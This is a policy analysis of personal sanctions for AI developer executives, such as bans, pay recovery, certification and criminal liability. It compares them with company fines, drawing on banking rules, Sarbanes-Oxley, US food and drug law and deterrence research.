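Published proposals for AI have mostly borrowed parts of the banking regime. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and many colleagues, discussed licences for releasing such models, and perhaps for developing them. Lord Holmes's bill in the UK would have required AI officers, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a senior officer's signature. None of these proposals combined approval of individuals, written responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps.

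The FCA's review suggests that companies in a technological arms race may put growth above everything else and treat fines as a price worth paying, and that personal accountability could restrain them. This argument for the full combination was written about finance, but it applies at least as well to AI developers as to banks, because AI developers are in such a race.

Opponents of licensing object that it would protect established companies from new competitors that can't afford the lawyers. Anderljung and his colleagues acknowledged this danger. Limiting the rules to the few companies with the most capable models would reduce it, and a duty to name managers costs far less than a licence.

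Another objection is that companies would choose a scapegoat. A developer could give a junior safety manager responsibility for everything while its chief executive controlled the release schedule. Banking rules guard against this by specifying which jobs count as senior management functions and requiring firms to assign each responsibility to someone who holds one of those jobs. An AI law that let companies choose freely would lack that protection.

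The objection that these rules are unfair is harder to answer, because nobody can yet say with confidence what a reasonable head of research would do about some risks. Lawmakers could start with duties that are already clear, such as telling the regulator the truth, following the company's own safety framework and passing test results to the board. They could add a general duty to take reasonable steps once guidance and experience have clarified what it requires. Bank executives already had decades of rules to guide them when they became subject to such a duty, and they are still asking the FCA what it means for AI.

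## Do personal sanctions work better than company fines?

Nobody has shown that personal sanctions work better than company fines, and studies of deterrence are too weak to rank the two. Economists give good reasons for adding personal sanctions when the law caps company fines or when a company cannot control its managers, and both problems can arise at AI developers. But companies can undo many personal sanctions, for instance by paying a manager's fine, and prosecutors have seldom used the strictest laws they have.

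### When is a company fine enough?

Suppose a breach causes €100 million of harm and the authorities catch one breach in four. A fine of €100 million would then cost companies only €25 million per breach on average, which gives them too little reason to prevent breaches. The standard solution is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. In this case the fine would be €400 million, which averages €100 million per breach and so equals the harm.

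A company facing that fine has good reason to keep its staff from causing a breach. It can withhold bonuses or dismiss people, and it usually knows better than a regulator does which employees were careless, so the state would not need to punish anyone individually.

This reasoning fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth €10 billion has no more to lose from €50 billion of harm than from €10 billion. It also fails if the law caps the fine too low, as the AI Act may do at 3% of turnover. Managers also may not share the company's interests. An executive who plans to leave next year with a large bonus has little reason to worry about a fine the company might pay in three years. A founder may care more about beating a rival than about profit.

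*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) considers a company that wants careful staff but cannot punish them enough to make them careful. In its example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. This is clearly worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Reducing the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care.

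If the state adds a fine of $100,000, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. Three percentage points of that is about $4,000, twice the cost of care, so the employee becomes careful. The company also benefits, because it saves more from having fewer accidents than it spends on higher wages for people who risk a fine.

Polinsky and Shavell would subtract the employee's fine from the company's liability so that the two together equal the harm. They would also make the company liable for every accident but punish employees only for carelessness. An employee who can avoid punishment by meeting a clear standard has a strong reason to meet it, and if everyone does, the threat of prison deters carelessness without anyone being imprisoned. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise saw prison as a possible second-best option where a person's limited assets or a legal cap keeps fines too low.

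Fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own breaches, if it must pay the full fine for everything it finds. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared this strict liability with rules that reduce the penalty for companies that monitor their staff and report wrongdoing. They favoured a combination, in which the company is liable for every breach but pays much less if it has monitored and reported.

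### A worked example

In an invented example, a large developer can gain €2 billion by skipping the last safety tests and releasing a model before its rival, with a 20% chance that the authorities will find out and prove a breach. The fine would be €600 million, which is the most the Commission could impose on a provider with a turnover of €20 billion.

The developer's expected fine is €120 million, so releasing early is very profitable. Even if detection were certain, the developer would gain €1.4 billion after paying the fine. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be €10 billion to cancel out the gain from releasing early.

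The Head of Product decides when to release the model and will get a €3 million bonus for releasing it early. The table assumes that the authorities impose the sanction whenever they detect the breach, except where noted.

| Sanction | Expected cost to the Head of Product | More than the €3 million bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| Company fine of €600 million | Nothing directly | No |
| Personal fine of €1 million | €0.2 million | No |
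| Recovery of the bonus | €0.6 million | No |
| Recovery of the bonus and €15 million of deferred pay | €3.6 million | Yes |
| Ten-year ban that costs €20 million in lost pay | €4 million | Yes |
| Prison term the executive would pay €50 million to avoid | €10 million | Yes |
| The same prison term, if one detected case in five ends in conviction | €2 million | No |

Recovering the bonus is not enough to deter the executive, because they keep it if nobody detects the breach. The two prison rows show why a severe penalty can deter less than a mild one that is easier to impose.

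Certification instead makes a breach easier to prove. Suppose the Head of Product must sign a statement that the developer finished all its planned tests. If a false signature raises the chance of detection and proof to 40%, the expected cost of the ban doubles to €8 million. The company's expected fine also doubles, to €240 million, but that is still small compared with €2 billion.

The ban deters the Head of Product by only €1 million. The developer could overcome that by raising the bonus to €5 million, and the extra €2 million would be a thousandth of its gain. Unlike the company in Polinsky and Shavell's example, which wanted its employee to be careful, the developer profits from the breach, so it has a motive to offset the sanction.

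### Indemnities, insurance and pay

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) presents a mathematical model of companies with this motive. The company sets its manager's share of the profits, and the manager decides how much harmful but profitable activity to pursue. When the state fines the manager, the company can respond by offering a larger share.

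This can be expensive. In one of their examples, the fine is twice the manager's normal pay. To restore the manager's incentive, the company would have to raise the manager's share of profits from 0.4% to almost 9.3%, which would cost shareholders about eleven times the fine. A bonus for an early release is much cheaper because the company can tie it to a date without mentioning the skipped tests.

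When a manager is fined, the company's cheapest response is usually to pay the fine. It can do this directly through an indemnity, which turns the personal fine into a small company fine, or it can buy insurance that covers it. Alphabet, for example, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law allows. Delaware excludes insurance cover for deliberate crime or fraud, but according to Admati and colleagues the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, which is rare.

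Lawmakers can forbid companies from paying fines imposed on their staff. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying penalties it imposes on their employees, or from insuring against them. AI rules with personal fines would need a similar ban. An executive's prison sentence cannot be transferred to the company, but the company can pay for an expensive defence. Volkswagen paid to settle criminal charges against two of its executives.

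Polinsky and Shavell were more willing to allow insurance, as long as the employee's and the company's liabilities add up to the harm, since the company would then still have an incentive to demand care from its employees. A low cap on the company's fine removes that incentive.

Admati and colleagues also question discounts for good behaviour, which Arlen and Kraakman had supported. In one example, a voluntary compliance programme raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% in each period and cuts the company's fine by 40%. Misconduct becomes more profitable, the company does almost three times as much of it, and the expected harm rises by about a fifth. If the law required the same programme without a discount, the harm would fall by more than a quarter. But the voluntary programme reduces the harm if the fine is half as large.

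The AI Act contains a possible discount of this kind, because the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Signatories also give the AI Office more information, which should make detection more likely, so the overall effect is uncertain. The model shows what profit-seeking owners could do, not how AI developers behave. A developer whose directors must also serve a public purpose might not want to undo a sanction.

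### Studies of corporate deterrence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the most careful review of the evidence, but it is more than a decade old. It found 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate crime, and converted many of the results into correlations. Zero means no effect, and a positive number means punishment goes with less offending.

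For punishment alone, eleven results on offending by individuals had an average correlation of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14. Ten results on offending by companies averaged 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Both are compatible with no effect. Combinations of several measures did better, averaging 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies, both statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

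The review cannot show whether punishing the company or the manager works better, because it groups studies by whose offending they measured, not by who was punished. Some studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence. Real punishments for corporate crime are also usually mild and unlikely, so these studies reveal little about the effect of severe and likely ones.

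*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by an overlapping team, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Again, only combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. The paper recommends regular inspections with some education or cooperation. The research organisation 3ie has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one.

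Newer work has not closed the gap. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, while others did so often or never. Companies rarely faced criminal penalties, and nobody knows how civil, administrative and criminal cases together affect their behaviour. *Corporate Criminal Liability and Firm Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) also notes that countries usually change their rules on corporate crime slowly, so researchers can seldom make a clear comparison of before and after.

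Some evidence suggests that company fines are too low. Coffee (2022) argues that even record fines seldom move a company's share price and that companies can easily absorb them as a cost of doing business. But investors may have expected a fine before the announcement, so an unchanged share price does not prove that the fine was harmless.

### Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its regular financial reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case over a false certification even if the officer was only negligent.

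The SEC rarely charges executives with false certification. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, reports fewer than two dozen such cases against chief executives or finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 alone. It had never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and apparently only one solely over a knowingly false one. Most of the officers charged worked at small companies, and the certification charge was usually added to a fraud case.

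Certification might still work without prosecutions if signing makes executives check more carefully. Researchers have found investors' reactions easier to measure. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Bruce Haslem and two colleagues found that certification did not sway investors, who "had already sorted out which were good or bad", as Haslem told Florida State University (2007). This suggests that the signatures gave investors little new information, but it does not show whether executives corrected mistakes before signing.

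Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied how often companies replaced their chief executives after having to correct their published accounts. They compared companies subject to Section 404, the Act's rule on internal financial controls, with similar companies that were exempt. After the Act, the exempt companies replaced their chief executives more often than before, while those subject to the rule did so less often. Complying with the rule may have reassured outsiders, so that boards felt less need to dismiss anyone. An AI developer could likewise use a complete chart of responsibilities to reassure outsiders without dismissing anyone.

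A certificate for AI models would also be harder to write, because developers have no equivalent of accounting rules. An executive could more meaningfully certify narrower facts, such as which version the company tested, which tests it left unfinished and who approved the release.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

US food and drug law imposes one of the strictest forms of personal liability on executives. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets. The Food and Drug Administration had told Park about poor conditions in the company's warehouses, and he had failed to fix them. His fine was $250, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2016).

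*The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (FDLI, 2018) explains that under this doctrine, an officer commits a crime by failing to prevent or promptly correct a violation that they had the "responsibility and authority" to deal with. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the officer took part in the violation or knew about it, but the officer has a defence if prevention was objectively impossible.

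Prosecutors hardly used the doctrine for three decades. They revived it in 2007 against executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, who pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Two egg producers, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, were later each sentenced to three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak. Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017) notes that the sentences surprised many in the food industry. Levy's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* reports that Shaun Thaxter, a former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, was sentenced in October 2020 to six months in prison over the marketing of a treatment for opioid dependence.

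Prosecutors have tended to charge executives who they believe were personally involved. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022) examined cases against drug and device executives. In all but three, prosecutors alleged complicity or personal involvement, neither of which the responsible corporate officer doctrine requires. Most large settlements with drug and device companies over two decades led to no personal liability for executives. The study called for more prosecutions. Wasserstein and Ellison, two lawyers who write about food and drug law, disagreed in *No Walk in the Park* (2022).

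Federal policy has since moved further away from such cases. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order stating that criminal enforcement of regulatory offences without proof of intent is "generally disfavored", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026). The order revived a policy from the end of his first term that President Biden had revoked, according to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025). It does not abolish the doctrine, but executives' risk of prosecution will probably vary with the administration.

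These cases show that a legislature can make executives criminally liable without proof that they knew of a violation, and that prosecutors may still want such proof before they bring charges. They don't show whether food or medicine became safer. If Park's conviction led other executives to clean their warehouses, the violations it prevented would not appear in court records.

### Why prosecutors hesitate

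A criminal conviction requires strong proof against one person, which is hard to find when responsibility is spread across many people. The law professor Samuel Buell notes that it is harder to direct incentives at managers who did not personally commit the offence. Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did go to prison. Admati and colleagues consider them exceptions, because both ran closely held start-ups that went bankrupt and left unusually strong evidence.

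Civil regulators have a similar reputation. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticises the SEC for settling with large companies without pursuing the individuals responsible. However, a working paper by Justin Hopkins, described by UVA Darden, challenges the popular belief that executives who commit financial crimes get off lightly.

A document naming the responsible person would only partly help prosecutors, because it would not prove what that person knew or that a reasonable person would have acted differently.

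### Side effects of personal sanctions

The most serious danger is that companies will use junior or safety staff as scapegoats. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Lawmakers can limit which jobs can carry the responsibility, as banking rules do. They can also attach liability to the authority to approve or stop a release, which a company cannot easily give to a junior employee without losing control of its products.

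Personal liability also encourages defensive paperwork. A manager might order a 300-page risk assessment mainly to have something to show an investigator, or send every decision to a committee so that nobody makes it alone. Investigators could discourage this by asking what the manager did after learning of a problem and giving little credit for the amount of paperwork.

Good candidates may refuse the job. Polinsky and Shavell warned that if courts sometimes punish careful people by mistake, employees will take too much care or avoid useful activities. Higher pay would attract some candidates, and the few companies involved can afford it. But pay does not solve the problem if qualified people think the standard is unpredictable, which is another reason to start with clear duties.

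### Should a sanction reach the risk owner or the monitor?

The risk owner should normally face the sanction for an unsafe release, because the owner can delay it, add safeguards or repeat the tests. A monitor without a veto can only object, so banning both whenever a model caused harm would punish the monitor for someone else's decision.

The threat of personal punishment could also make the monitor worse at the job. A chief risk officer who fears punishment for any failure has reason to object to every release, and executives soon ignore someone who always objects. The officer may also avoid looking for problems, because finding them would create evidence that the officer knew. A protected post, like that of the head of compliance under the EU's Digital Services Act, suits this role better than the threat of punishment.

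Monitors still need duties of their own. A chief risk officer who hides a dangerous result or reports a test that never took place should face a sanction. So should a chief executive who overrules the risk owner or sets a schedule that leaves no time for the tests. Otherwise, the company could name one executive as the risk owner while another made the decisions.

Punishing owners only for dangers they knew about would reward them for not asking. Admati and colleagues argue that leaders should not be able to protect themselves through "willful ignorance." A rule could require owners to order certain tests before release, so that failing to find out would be a breach.

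### Can any sanction deter a catastrophe?

Sanctions imposed after the harm are much weaker when the risk is systemic. Suppose the early release in the example creates a 1% chance of a disaster that costs €1 trillion. The expected harm is €10 billion, five times the developer's gain of €2 billion. But if the developer is worth €100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most €1 billion and the release is still profitable. The Head of Product has a 1% chance of losing €20 million in future pay, an expected loss of €0.2 million, against a bonus of €3 million.

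This limit also applies to personal sanctions. Polinsky and Shavell observed that no employee involved in the Bhopal chemical disaster or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had assets close to the value of the harm. Prison is worse than a fine for most people, but a sentence for a disaster that kills thousands cannot be thousands of times longer than one for a single death.

The harm may also be hard to trace. If criminals use several companies' models to attack a power grid, investigators might never learn which model found the flaw they exploited. A developer could also release models carelessly for years without a disaster and conclude that its methods work.

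It therefore makes more sense to punish skipped tests than disasters. An official can check the test records for every release, whether or not anyone was harmed. In the example, the ban outweighs the original bonus once the chance of detection and proof exceeds 15%, while the capped company fine doesn't outweigh the company's gain even if detection and proof are certain. This is the best argument for adding personal sanctions to AI rules, as long as the company can't compensate the executive.

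The main options suit different failures:

| Sanction | Most useful for | Main weakness for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company fine | Failures that involve many people | The cap may be far below the gain or the harm |
| Ban | An executive who knowingly skips required steps | Hard to enforce abroad, and may remove scarce expertise |
| Pay recovery | Bonuses that reward speed | Needs large deferred payments, and a company willing to reclaim them |
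| Certification | Specific facts about tests and approvals | Becomes routine if nobody checks the statements |
| Criminal liability | Lies, destroyed evidence and defiance of a regulator's order | Needs strong proof, and prosecutors seldom use it |

Governments can encourage companies to recover pay from executives involved in wrongdoing. The US Justice Department announced a pilot programme that reduces penalties for companies that do this, according to The Corporate Governance Institute. AI developers pay many of their senior staff in shares, so recovering pay would be practical if staff had to wait several years before selling the shares.

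Company fines remain necessary alongside personal sanctions. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that company liability also helps deter individuals, partly by expressing society's disapproval. Logue et al. (2026) describe a "hybrid model" for preventing bank runs, which fines the firm and sanctions the individual. An AI version could fine the developer for releasing a model before testing was finished and ban the executive who knew this and approved the release.
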